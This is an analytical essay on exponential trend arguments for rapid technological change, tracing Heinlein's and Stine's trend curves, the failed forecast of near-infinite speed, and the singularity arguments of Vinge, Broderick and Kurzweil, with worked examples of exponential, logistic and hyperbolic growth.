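# Exponential Trend Arguments for Rapid Technological Change and the Record of Science Fiction Predictions

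## The trend argument and the objection from the forecasting record

A trend argument for rapid technological change infers from the past growth of some technical capacity that very large changes in human life are close. A capacity is a quantity that engineers can measure, such as the top speed of vehicles, the energy under one person's control or the computation that a dollar buys. The argument requires past growth to have been exponential, meaning that the quantity grew by a constant factor in each equal period. The predicted change is transformative, meaning that it would alter how people live and work at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

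The Australian writer Damien Broderick made the argument at book length in *The Spike* (1997, revised 2001), drawing on curves that science fiction magazines had printed decades earlier. Defenders often add that writers who thought this way foresaw spaceflight when most scientists thought it was generations away. Critics answer that early science fiction forecasts were hit-or-miss, and that their record looks good only because people forget the misses.

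### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument is short:

1. A technological capacity has grown exponentially over a long period.
2. The growth will continue for some decades.
3. Enough of that capacity brings transformative change.
4. Therefore transformative change is near.

Few people dispute the past growth, at least for computing. The historian Michael Bess, in the essay *Appendix L*, says that no one can deny Moore's law, the doubling of the density of circuits on a microchip every two years. He objects to the claim that the growth will continue, because a doubling projected indefinitely soon leads to absurd results. Defenders differ over how firmly to state that claim. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), calls the exponential trend a law and regards the outcome as inevitable. Broderick (2001) was more guarded, writing in *Excerpts from The Spike*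 that the farther anyone projects a trend, the less reliable it becomes.

The premise about transformation is a different kind of claim, because graphs of circuits or speeds don't measure changes in human life. Broderick conceded that ordinary improvements, such as extra cable channels or a telephone in a place that had none, may make life a little better without revolutionizing the world. He expected the break to come from machines as intelligent as people that could go on to improve themselves. In this he followed Vernor Vinge, the American computer scientist and novelist whose term "technological singularity" names the point beyond which superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable. Broderick called it "the Spike," after the shape of the curve.

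People cite the forecasting record separately from the argument's four steps, as a reason to listen to those who reason this way because they were right before. G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer who also wrote science fiction, did this in 1961 in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*. He wrote that scientists in 1930 expected no controlled nuclear reaction before 2000, but physicists achieved one about ten years after that forecast. He thought science fiction writers had also been too cautious, but that their predictions were still "an order of magnitude better" than those of professional scientists. He supported that figure with a few examples but no count.

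Critics tend to attack this support first because readers without technical training can judge it more easily than the rest of the case, using only a list of old forecasts. If the critics succeed, the trend argument loses a reason for confidence but keeps its premises, which then need evidence of their own. A good record would also prove less than defenders may hope, because a correct forecast supports the trend argument only if the forecaster reached it by extending a trend. A novelist may instead have given a character a pocket telephone because the plot needed one.

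### Exponential, S-curve and hyperbolic growth

Much of the disagreement is about which kind of curve the past data are part of. The table shows four quantities that all start at 1. The quantity in the linear row, included for comparison, increases by the same amount every period.

| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
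| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
| S-curve, ceiling 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 13.9 | 24.4 | 39.3 | 56.4 | 72.1 | 83.8 | 91.2 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 | 10 | infinite |

A quantity shows **exponential growth** when it grows at a rate proportional to its present size. The equation is dx/dt = kx, and its solution is x(t) = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value and k is the growth rate. The curve keeps getting steeper, but its value is finite at every date. It has no moment when it "takes off". On ordinary graph paper it seems to lie flat for a long time and then shoot upward, but changing the vertical scale moves the bend to another date. On semi-logarithmic paper, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor, the curve is a straight line.

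A quantity growing exponentially at rate k doubles in a time T = ln 2 / k, or about 0.693/k. Broderick mentions that in the mid-1990s the number of Internet nodes was rising by 30 percent a month. For that rate, k is ln 1.3, or about 0.262 per month, so T is a little over two and a half months. At that pace, the number of nodes would grow by a factor of about 23 in one year and about 47 trillion in ten years, an increase that no network on Earth could accommodate.

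Doubling times also explain why defenders can be vague about how much capacity is "enough". Broderick reports that optimists thought a machine a hundred or a thousand times better than the hardware of 1995 might match a human mind, while others wanted far more. With a doubling every two years, a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or twenty years. If the optimists were wrong by a factor of a thousand and the task needs a millionfold increase, the date moves back by only another twenty years. The forecast is much more sensitive to whether the doubling continues. If growth stops after eight doublings, capacity has risen 256-fold, which is short of even the thousandfold increase.

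In **S-curve (logistic) growth**, a quantity grows almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling K. The equation is dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K), and its solution is x(t) = K / (1 + ((K − x₀)/x₀)e^(−kt)). While x is small compared with K, the factor (1 − x/K) is close to 1; as x nears K, the factor approaches zero and so does the growth rate. The physicist John Platt (1965) compared the exponential rise of many technical indices to the growth of a bacterial colony, which doubles each generation until it begins to exhaust its nutrient. He thought growth in every field would eventually slow in the same way.

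The two curves look alike at first, which is awkward for both sides. In the table they differ by about 6 percent after three periods, less than the error in many historical measurements. A person with data only up to that point could not tell whether the ceiling was 100 or a million, or whether there was one at all. A good exponential fit to the past is therefore evidence of past growth but, taken alone, very weak evidence about when the growth will end.

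In **hyperbolic growth**, the growth rate itself rises with the quantity. The simplest case is dx/dt = kx², with the solution x(t) = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), which becomes infinite at the finite date t = 1/(kx₀). In the table, that date is period 10. The first doubling takes five periods, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the ten periods. For most of that time, the hyperbolic row is below even the linear one.

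*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that growth of the form dx/dt = kx^r is exponential when r equals 1 and reaches infinity at a finite date when r is greater than 1. Mathematicians call such a date a singularity, and futurists took the word from them. But some growth is faster than any exponential and still finite at every date. If dx/dt = x log x, for example, x grows as a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. So a trend that bends upward on a semi-logarithmic plot is growing faster than exponentially over the period plotted, but this alone does not show that it will reach infinity at a finite date.

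No one needs to believe that a hyperbolic trend will actually reach infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the predicted infinity as a sign that the model must stop fitting before that date, much as physicists treat singularities in their own equations. A hyperbola might still describe a large part of the rise better than an exponential does, but the basic trend argument requires only exponential growth that lasts long enough.

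### Why exponential change takes people by surprise

Someone who expects the next decade to bring roughly as much change as the last one is extending a straight line. If growth is exponential, this estimate is far too low, because each doubling adds more than all the earlier growth put together. *Intuition and exponential growth* retells an old legend in which the inventor of chess asks a ruler for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The thirty-second square needs about two billion grains, and the sixty-fourth about nine quintillion.

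Psychologists have studied the error, called exponential growth bias, since the 1970s. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* quotes the economists Stango and Zinman, who define the bias as a "pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions" when judging them by intuition. The bias occurs even among people with advanced education in mathematics.

In March 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to estimate the number of cases in their country on each of the past five days. The averaged answers formed nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they understated the growth by 45.7 percent. In another experiment, the researchers told participants the current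 number of cases and that it doubled every three days. Participants who estimated the number fifteen days ahead in three-day steps gave final estimates 173 percent higher than those who estimated it in one go. Five doublings in fifteen days multiply the number of cases by 32, while adding the first three days' increase five times multiplies it by only six.

This gives the trend argument limited support. People tend to feel that forecasts of exponential change are too extreme whether or not the forecasts are sound, which is a reason to discount that feeling. It is not a reason to think that a particular process will keep doubling. The American count grew exponentially that March and, according to Lammers and colleagues, reached 200,000 by the end of the month. If it had kept doubling every three days, it would have passed the country's population of some 330 million in about five weeks, but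 growth did not stay exponential through the spring.

Stine had argued that people make a similar error about technology, though he offered no experimental evidence. He wrote that laymen expect the curve of progress to level off from today and scientists expect it to keep its present slope, so both predict too little. His remedy was a steeper curve, but a forecast that avoids the linear error can still be badly wrong. His own speed curve had manned vehicles reaching near-infinite speeds by 1982.

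Broderick gives a case in which progress did exceed expectations. A 1997 estimate was that a million-digit prime number would be found within a decade. By June 1999, the largest known prime had more than two million digits. Broderick took this as a sign that Moore's law was holding up well. But the result was partly due to the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, in which volunteers pooled their computers, and adding machines to a search is different from improving each machine.

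### Broderick and the place of science fiction

Broderick (1944–2025) came from Melbourne and wrote both science fiction and criticism of it. His doctorate, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Broderick, Damien*, dealt with the semiotics of fiction, science and science fiction, and his most influential critical study was *Reading by Starlight* (1995). His novels won four Ditmar and three Aurealis awards, the main Australian prizes in the field, according to Rich Horton's *Damien Broderick, April 22, 1944* in Black Gate (2025). *The Spike* first came out in Australia in 1997 with the subtitle *Accelerating into the Unimaginable Future*, and Tor published a revised edition in New York in 2001. Broderick (2012) called it the first book-length consideration of the technological singularity. In a 1999 radio interview, reproduced in the broadcaster Ramona Koval's *Vale Damien Broderick, Australian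 SF writer, thinker and futurist*, he said he was trying "to confront the reality of exponential change".

Broderick did not claim the idea as his own. In *The Spike* he cited Stine's article, published in the magazine *Analog* in 1961, and he later traced the idea back to an essay by the American novelist Robert A. Heinlein in the February 1952 issue of *Galaxy*. Heinlein had drawn a graph of what he called the curve of human achievement. Science fiction magazines may have printed such curves early because writers of technically careful science fiction had to extrapolate for a living. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge suggests that these writers were the first to feel the singularity's effect on their work, as "an opaque wall across the future".

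The same writers, Heinlein above all, are the usual examples of successful prediction, though how successful they were depends a good deal on who is scoring. The novelist John C. Wright, in *Robert Heinlein's Famous Predictions*, counts Heinlein's forecast of interplanetary travel as accurate because robot probes now make the journey. Black Gate's *Robert A. Heinlein Predicts the Future… of 2000!* lists solar system travel for everyone among the misses, but credits Heinlein with predicting a telephone small enough to carry in a handbag.

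There are also reasons to doubt that science fiction writers know much about the future. Observational Epidemiology's *We'll largely skip over the author's fixation on casual nudity* (2018) points out that the dramatic side of the future drew most of them to the genre, and that they competed to amaze their readers. Some writers reject the role of forecaster themselves. The Scottish novelist Iain Banks told an audience in 2012 that it was a very common mistake to imagine that a science fiction writer knows anything about the future, in an exchange that opens Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future*. Black Gate notes that the issue of *Galaxy* that carried Heinlein's graph opened with an article by his fellow writer L. Sprague de Camp on how earlier science fiction predictions had failed.

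## Heinlein's and Stine's trend curves, and the speed curve that failed

Heinlein's graph appeared in "Where To?", an article in the February 1952 issue of Galaxy. Publishers reprinted it for decades. The reprints listed in Author Wars' *Where To?*, an online bibliography entry, include a 1955 anthology and Heinlein's own collection *Expanded Universe* (1980).

### Heinlein's four curves

The solid line on the graph stood for the progress of the past century. Heinlein meant it to cover many things at once, including the use of power, the speed of transport, the number of scientific workers and the growth of knowledge. From its end he drew four dotted lines, one for each way in which the curve might continue:

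1. Progress stops and the line runs flat. Heinlein connected this view with a story about a patent official who resigned because everything had already been invented.
2. Progress goes on for a while, then meets diminishing returns and levels off, as in an S-curve.
3. Progress goes on at its present rate, along a straight line that touches the curve at its end. Heinlein thought that only very daring people would predict this much.
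4. The curve goes on getting steeper.

The lines separate quickly. If achievement has risen from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 in equal periods, then three periods later it is still 8 on the first line, 11.5 on the second (assuming each increase is half the one before), 20 on the third, and 64 on the fourth.

Heinlein chose the fourth. He wrote that there was no mathematical, scientific or historical reason to expect the curve to flatten, or even to continue in a straight line. He told readers to expect at least eight times as much change in the next fifty years as in the past fifty. If change increased eightfold every half-century, the curve would be an exponential that doubles in a little under seventeen years.

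This reasoning puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects a slowdown. But growth toward a ceiling looks exponential early on, so seeing no reason for a slowdown is weak evidence that none is coming. Black Gate also notes that Heinlein put no numbers on the graph, and speed, power and knowledge have no common unit, so nobody can check which of the four lines history has followed. Readers can grade only the specific forecasts he printed with it.

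### Stine and the Air Force speed chart

Stine attached quantities and dates to his curves. His essay "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative" appeared in *Analog* in May 1961, and the anthologist Judith Merril reprinted part of it as "How to Think a Science Fiction Story". Stine had worked on rockets at the White Sands range in New Mexico until the launch of Sputnik. By 1961 he was looking for promising new technologies for a research company in New York. One of his close associates there was Colonel William O. Davis, a former chief of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research.

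According to Stine, members of that office drew a speed curve in 1953 to convince people that space flight was becoming a reality. His own version starts in 30,000 BC with a man running at about 10 mph, followed by a horse at 30 mph. Trains went from 10 mph in 1830 to 128 mph in 1905. Aeroplanes flew at 30 mph in 1903, 200 mph in the 1920s, 500 mph in the late 1930s and twice the speed of sound in 1952.

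The points are rough, and they depend on whether speed is measured over the ground or through the air. The Wright brothers' first flight covered 120 feet in 12 seconds, or 6.8 mph over the ground. Stine's figure of 30 mph is close to its airspeed, which was higher because the Wrights were flying into a strong wind. *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly on The Technium, gives the speed as 6.8 kph, apparently because the units were mixed up.

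Stine wrote that the officers used the chart to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957 and escape velocity, the speed needed to leave Earth for good, soon afterward. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Broderick told the story in *The Spike*, and The Technium quotes him and agrees that the curve was right, adding that even the most optimistic visionaries of 1953 did not expect a Moon landing before about 2000.

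If the story is accurate, the forecast was impressive, but a plain exponential through Stine's aeroplane figures does not produce it. Speed rose from 30 mph in 1903 to about 1,320 mph in 1952, doubling about every nine years. At that rate, it would reach the 17,500 mph needed for orbit in the mid-1980s. Even the faster rate between 1947 and 1952, when aeroplanes went from one to two times the speed of sound, gives a date of about 1971. To arrive at 1957, the officers must have either drawn a line that bent upward or counted rockets as well as aeroplanes.

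The forecasters already had data on rockets. The German V-2 had flown at more than 3,000 mph during the Second World War, so The Technium exaggerates in claiming that none of the necessary technology existed in 1953. Stine, Broderick and Kelly all wrote after Sputnik, when the forecast was worth retelling because it had proved correct.

Some forecasters got the dates right without any such curve. Merril's introduction to Stine describes a timetable that *Look* magazine compiled from well-informed sources in January 1960. The timetable put men in orbit by the end of 1961 and the first man on the Moon between 1967 and 1969, and both came true. Two years earlier, the scientists whose opinions *Look* pooled had put the first manned satellite between 1970 and 1980, while Stine had said 1967. Experience with launches had moved the estimates about a decade earlier.

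### From a rising curve to infinite speed

Stine noticed that the speed curve bent upward even on semi-logarithmic paper, where an exponential is a straight line. His figures show the doubling time shrinking from about twenty years for trains between 1830 and 1905 to about nine for aeroplanes between 1903 and 1952. The jump from twice the speed of sound to orbital speed, which Yuri Gagarin reached in April 1961, amounted to a doubling every two and a half years. But that last acceleration came from a single change, from aeroplanes to rockets.

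Stine then replotted the points with a logarithmic scale for speed and a reversed logarithmic scale for time, but the curve still bent upward. He concluded that manned vehicles would reach near-infinite speeds by 1982, and worried that even this might be too conservative.

A reversed logarithmic scale measures the years remaining before a chosen end date. An exponential curve flattens out on this scale, while a hyperbola that reaches infinity on the end date can be a straight line. If a curve still bends upward, it may reach infinity before that date, or the bend may not last.

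Speed rose from 30 mph in 1903 to 17,500 mph in 1961, a factor of 583. That is 9.2 doublings in 58 years, or one every 6.3 years. If this exponential trend had continued, speed would have doubled another 3.3 times by 1982, a roughly tenfold increase to 176,000 mph. Starting from the Wrights' speed over the ground raises the forecast to about 300,000 mph. At one doubling every 6.3 years, speed would not reach that of light, about 671 million mph, until 2057.

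| Year | Speed if it doubles every 6.3 years (mph) | Fastest crewed speed up to that year (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 30 | 30 |
| 1952 | 6,500 | about 1,320 |
| 1961 | 17,500 | 17,500 |
| 1969 | 42,000 | 24,791 |
| 1982 | 176,000 | 24,791 |
| 2026 | 22 million | 24,791 |

Only hyperbolic growth gives an infinite speed, and the date depends on how strongly hyperbolic the growth is. If speed v grows as dv/dt = kv^r, with r greater than 1, and the curve passes through the same points in 1903 and 1961, an r of 2 makes speed infinite about five weeks after the 1961 point. An r of about 1.21 gives Stine's date of 1982, and an r of 1.1 gives 2026.

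His figure for 1952 could have narrowed the choice. A curve that also passes close to that point has an r of about 1.4 and reaches infinity around 1966, so even a reader who accepted the hyperbola had little reason to prefer 1982.

### The record since 1961

Thomas Stafford, John Young and Eugene Cernan set the crewed speed record on 26 May 1969, when Apollo 10 re-entered the atmosphere returning from the Moon. Ars Technica's *The fastest humans in the galaxy just got a spiffy patch* (2026) gives the speed as 24,791 mph, and IFLScience gives 24,816 mph. Either figure is about 1.4 times orbital speed, which is half a doubling in eight years.

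The four astronauts of Artemis II, who flew around the Moon in April 2026, came close to Apollo 10's speed record but did not beat it. NASA put their top speed at 24,664 mph. NDTV's *We Came In Fast And Hot* (2026) reports that the pilot, Victor Glover, said onboard screens had shown 29,839 mph and that NASA might release a new number. In June, Ars Technica still gave the lower figure and credited Apollo 10 with the record.

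The two speeds are similar because Earth's gravity sets them. A capsule that coasts back from the Moon reaches the atmosphere at slightly less than escape velocity, about 25,000 mph, no matter how powerful the rocket that launched it. So Glover's higher reading is hard to accept as a speed relative to Earth.

Unmanned craft have gone much faster. NASA's Parker Solar Probe reached about 430,000 mph relative to the Sun in December 2024, though it gained that speed by falling toward the Sun. Its record doesn't support Stine's forecast, which was that manned vehicles would reach near-infinite speed more than forty years earlier.

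### Why the speed curve levelled off

Stine understood part of the reason himself. He wrote that the speed of each new kind of vehicle rose sharply and then levelled off at a practical limit. The combined curve kept climbing because a vehicle based on a new concept took over each time, so it can continue only if someone invents the next vehicle. The Technium describes the same pattern as a series of overlapping S-curves that together look like one long exponential.

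Stine did not know of a vehicle that could outrun the rocket, but he reasoned from the curve that one must be coming, and predicted "a true scientific breakthrough of major importance" within twenty years. He admitted that he had no idea how it would work, though he mentioned anti-gravity as a possibility. His evidence was that faster vehicles had appeared a few times before, as when the train followed the horse and the aeroplane followed the train. No faster vehicle has since succeeded the rocket for carrying people.

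Chemical rockets themselves are a poor means of exponential growth in speed. A rocket gains speed by throwing propellant backward, and the rocket equation gives the mass it needs:

m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/u)

Here m₀ is the mass at the start, m₁ the mass when the propellant is gone, Δv the gain in speed and u the speed of the exhaust. For the best chemical engines, u is about 10,000 mph. A gain of 25,000 mph then requires a starting mass about 12 times the final mass, 50,000 mph requires about 148 times, and 176,000 mph requires 44 million times. If speed grew exponentially, the required starting mass would grow as a double exponential. Electric engines with much faster exhaust have driven probes, but their thrust is weak and none has yet carried people.

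The Technium contrasts vehicles with computer chips. Smaller circuits are cheaper and faster, so engineers could keep improving chips by shrinking them. Faster vehicles need more energy, and the energy of motion rises with the square of the speed.

There was also less reason to go faster. Four years before Apollo 10, Platt (1965) asked in *The Step to Man* how long the acceleration of travel could go on and answered that "it is finished". He pointed out that a vehicle at about 17,000 mph is in orbit, and that more speed doesn't help it get from one place on Earth to another. He expected people would still explore the Moon and planets, but thought existing rockets were already fast enough for the solar system.

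Platt expected money to run short too. His example was the particle accelerator, whose energy had risen tenfold every seven years for 35 years. The next machine under discussion would cost far more than 100 million dollars, and scientists in other fields were protesting. Money also limited space flight. NASA's share of American federal spending fell from a peak of about 4.4 percent in 1966 to about 1 percent by 1975. After December 1972, nobody flew to the Moon until Artemis II.

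Platt was right about speed but wrong to think that computers were also approaching a plateau. Computer designers told him that a further factor of 10 or 100 was in sight, and he wrote that the speed of light would soon limit the machines. The Technium counts about 25 doublings in the fifty years of Moore's law, a roughly 33-million-fold increase. Platt had identified a real physical limit in both fields, but computing was much further from its limit.

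### Energy, lifespans and the other curves

Stine wrote that all the trend curves, including the one for speed, would become vertical before 2000. He predicted that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun generates.

Stine supported this by comparing a feudal baron, who had the labour of all his serfs, to a modern driver, whose car engine supplies more energy than they did. A 200-horsepower engine delivers about 150 kilowatts, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which is 71 doublings more. To reach the Sun's output in twenty years, the energy one person controls would have had to double every three and a half months. Stine saw that so much energy would need somewhere to go, but he left the problem as a question for writers. The Sun's whole output, if it went into the Earth, would be enough to blow the planet apart in about a week.

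Broderick used the energy forecast to test the speed forecast. He suggested that if nothing can travel faster than light, "near-infinite" might mean close to the speed of light. He estimated that a 100-ton starship travelling at 99.99 percent of that speed would have the energy of more than 220 million megatons of explosive. The standard relativistic formula gives about 150 million, which the Sun radiates in less than two milliseconds. The two forecasts were at least consistent with each other. Stine advised writers never to extend one curve while holding everything else constant. But combining curves does not correct an error they share, and Stine had assumed that none of them would reach a limit.

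Stine also predicted that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. Rising life expectancy could make this happen only if it eventually rose by at least a year every year. In the United States it rose from about 47 years in 1900 to about 70 in 1960, or roughly 0.4 years per year. Much of that increase came from preventing childhood deaths, a gain that can't be repeated. The trend Stine relied on has slowed since 1960, with life expectancy rising to about 79, at less than half the earlier pace. The oldest people in his group are now in their mid-twenties, so their lifespans can't yet test his prediction.

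His best forecast was that the number of circuits in computers would keep rising steeply, which it did. He also asked whether the machines would think. He suggested that engineers might match the human brain's circuit count by 1970, which was far too early, and his figure of four billion circuits for the brain was a guess.

### Sullivan's criticism and Stine's reply

Thirty-five years later, Stine's essay came up on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would greatly extend human life and abilities. In a message of 2 December 1996 headed *PREDICTION: Naive extrapolation*, Sullivan (1996) quoted Stine's forecasts and compared each with what had happened. On the energy forecast he asked, "Where is my super-atomic blaster ray?" He pointed out that population, which Stine had expected to outgrow the planet early in the twenty-first century, had levelled off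 in many countries.

Gregory Sullivan called Stine's essay essential reading for anyone interested in the singularity, said that it already contained many of the idea's key elements, and allowed that Stine might be "more right than wrong" in outline. He thought the lifespan forecast could still come largely true if nanotechnology, the building of materials and machines atom by atom, succeeded quickly. But he criticized Stine's method, because Stine had trusted the dramatic shape of the speed graph without asking what would keep it rising.

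Broderick (1996) answered within hours. While writing *The Spike*, he had asked Stine about what he called Stine's "absurd hyper-predictions", and Stine had replied only that "Science Fiction is STILL too conservative".

Stine's sequel had the same title. Author Wars' *State of the Art* dates it to the January 1985 issue of *Analog*, though Broderick gives 1986. By then the dates for infinite speed and solar energy had passed, and Stine left them out. He now predicted that in a hundred years, barring very bad luck and poor management, people everywhere would be numerous, rich and largely in control of nature. This forecast was much more cautious, and most people who read it in 1985 would not live long enough to check it.

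The list returned to the subject in October 1997. Sullivan (1997) quoted another member, Hal Finney, who had observed that extending the records for human speed and altitude from about 1970 would have led people to expect humans at Jupiter by 2000. Broderick (1997) then posted his passage on Stine from *The Spike*, in which he calls the trend curves "totally bogus", just lines drawn through four or five unrelated histories. He wrote that runners keep breaking records, but nobody concludes that one will someday run a mile in a tenth of a second.

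The same objection applies to the Air Force chart, which Broderick admired and which joined up much the same vehicles. The two forecasts differ in the state of technology at the time. In 1953, engineers already had rockets and needed to make them several times faster, and the forecast was for four years ahead. In 1961, Stine was forecasting twenty-one years ahead, for a vehicle that nobody knew how to build.

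Broderick thought much of what Stine described might still arrive, perhaps fifty or a hundred years late. A century's delay would be about five times the period Stine had allowed. The delay did not persuade Broderick that the Spike was an illusion, because his own case rested mainly on machines that could improve themselves.

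## Vinge, Kurzweil and Broderick on accelerating growth

Stine extended his curves without knowing what would keep them rising. The writers who revived the trend argument in the 1990s argued that growth would continue because computers help people design better computers and might one day do the designing themselves. Their argument also assumes less than Stine's, since speed, energy and lifespan can all level off as long as computation keeps growing.

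### Vinge's argument from computer hardware

In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium in March 1993, Vinge (1993) argued that people would create an intelligence greater than their own within thirty years. He inferred this from computer hardware, which had improved along a steady curve for decades. The intelligence might be a computer, a large network together with its users, a person working through a very close link to a machine, or a human mind improved by biology. All but the biological route depend on better hardware. Having several routes made Vinge more confident, since only one of them has to work.

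Vinge then argued that progress would speed up sharply because a greater intelligence would be doing the research, including research into still greater intelligences. He compared this to evolution. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, while people can test ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected a similar jump when machines could run such tests faster than people can. He credited the central point to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity would also design better machines.

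A simple calculation, not Vinge's own, shows how strong this feedback could be. Suppose that engineers need eighteen months to double a computer's speed, and that a program as capable as those engineers takes over the work. After the first doubling it thinks twice as fast, so the next takes nine months, the one after that four and a half, and so on. All the doublings fit into three years, which makes the growth hyperbolic. But this is true only if nothing besides thinking takes time. Building a chip factory takes years however quickly its designers think, so any real runaway would be slower, perhaps much slower.

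Vinge was less sure how much hardware a mind needs. He described a workshop held in August 1992 by the computer company Thinking Machines, where a minority thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most participants expected machines to match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the machines could be short by a factor of ten billion.

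With a doubling every eighteen months, a factor of ten billion takes only about fifty years, but Vinge did not rely on that arithmetic. He wrote that if neurons were so powerful, the singularity might never happen. Hardware curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvement. He therefore treated the doubling as dependent on automation keeping up, which is more careful than treating it as a law, and he described in advance what failure would look like.

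Vinge thought that if the singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it. Every advance in automation gives an economic or military advantage to whoever has it, so he thought a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He said he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Vinge's paper largely took the hardware trend as given, while Kurzweil tried to explain it. The obvious objection to any such trend is that exponential growth always ends, as when rabbits reach a new continent and run out of food. Scientific American makes this objection to Moore's law, describing the law as the straightest part of a logistic curve whose slow beginning and eventual levelling off lie outside the plotted period.

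Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, agreed that Moore's law, which he called an S-curve, would end. He expected this no later than 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. But he argued that computation per dollar would keep rising, because when one method nears its limit, engineers replace it with another that starts a new S-curve from a higher level.

Kurzweil's evidence was a plot of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed a thousand dollars bought at constant prices. The machines used five methods in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, but the growth began long before them. By his figures, the growth also accelerated, with speed per dollar doubling every three years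 between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

This is a good answer to the objection, because the limit on how small a transistor can be does not show how much computing people could get from something else. A critic in 1940 could have correctly calculated the top speed of a mechanical relay and still been very wrong about how fast computers would become.

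Kurzweil also explained why technology should differ from rabbits, which use up their food. He thought the main resource for innovation was the stock of methods and tools left by earlier innovation, which grows with use. For example, engineers use today's computers to design the next ones. He accepted that matter and energy ultimately limit computation, but calculated that nobody would come near that limit in the twenty-first century.

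Kurzweil cited the human genome project as a case where critics had ignored exponential growth. When the project began, they pointed out that it would take thousands of years at the sequencing speed of the time. The project had a fifteen-year schedule and finished slightly early, because sequencing kept getting faster.

Kurzweil claimed much more than this for his law. He applied it to all technology and to biological evolution, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, and wrote that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade. The twenty-first century would then contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. Doubling every ten years gives only about 15,000, but he thought the doubling was itself speeding up, which would account for the difference. Progress has no unit, unlike computation per dollar, so neither figure is a measurement. The result depends on which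 events someone chooses to list as important, and people tend to know of more such events from recent times.

### The mathematics of the law

Kurzweil supported the law with a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to power:

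V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Putting these together gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, the equation for exponential growth. To explain why the growth had quickened, he added spending on computers, N, which he assumed was growing exponentially at a rate g. Knowledge then accumulates in proportion to N times V, and the solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂N₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

where W₀ and N₀ are the starting values. This is a double exponential, as Kurzweil said it would be, although the solution he printed is different. In his version the exponent grows only as the square of time, which is faster than an exponential but slower than a double one. The slip doesn't harm his conclusion, because the equations themselves lead to the growth he claimed. The curve he fitted to the data is a proper double exponential as well. Its doubling time is about four years in 1900, a little over two in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and four months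 in 2100.

Kurzweil said explicitly that growth rates stay finite even on this curve. He also said there is no mathematical break, only a period when change becomes too fast for people as they are now to follow. His curve has no equivalent of Stine's near-infinite speeds.

The model rests on assumptions that twentieth-century data cannot confirm for later centuries. Spending on computers can outgrow the rest of the economy only until it takes up most of it, after which the growth of N has to slow. A greater weakness is the assumption that a unit of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge. If easy discoveries come first, each later one requires more computing. Suppose that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the square root of computing power. With spending held constant, W then grows only as the square of time and takes longer and longer to double. The feedback Kurzweil described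 remains, but it is too weak to produce exponential growth.

### What successive S-curves require

The theory of successors also does not specify when the next technology will arrive or how much better it will be. Broderick reports that Vinge had described the same pattern in a February 1995 lecture, saying that technologies are usually "a superposition of saturating curves", with one taking over as another falls away. Whether the sum of such curves is exponential depends on their spacing. The table assumes that each technology has ten times the capacity of the one before, and varies only the wait between them.

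| Wait between technologies | Years in which the first five begin | Overall growth |
|---|---|---|
| Always ten years | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | Exponential, doubling every three years |
| Ten years, then twice as long each time | 0, 10, 30, 70, 150 | Slower than any exponential |
| Ten years, then half as long each time | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Hyperbolic, infinite in year 20 |
| Ten years, with nothing after the third | 0, 10, 20 | Levels off |

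The size of each improvement also matters. If new technologies arrive at regular intervals and each adds the same amount of capacity, overall growth is linear. Successive S-curves can therefore produce almost any kind of growth, and Kurzweil needs a reason to expect new technologies to arrive regularly and each increase capacity by a similar proportion.

One reason he gave was that replacement had already happened at least four times in computing. Stine could have made the same argument about transport, since four replacements had taken his speed curve from runners to rockets. No fifth has come for carrying people, so past replacements are poor evidence that another will follow. The crewed speed record is also evidence against Kurzweil's claim that his law covers all technology.

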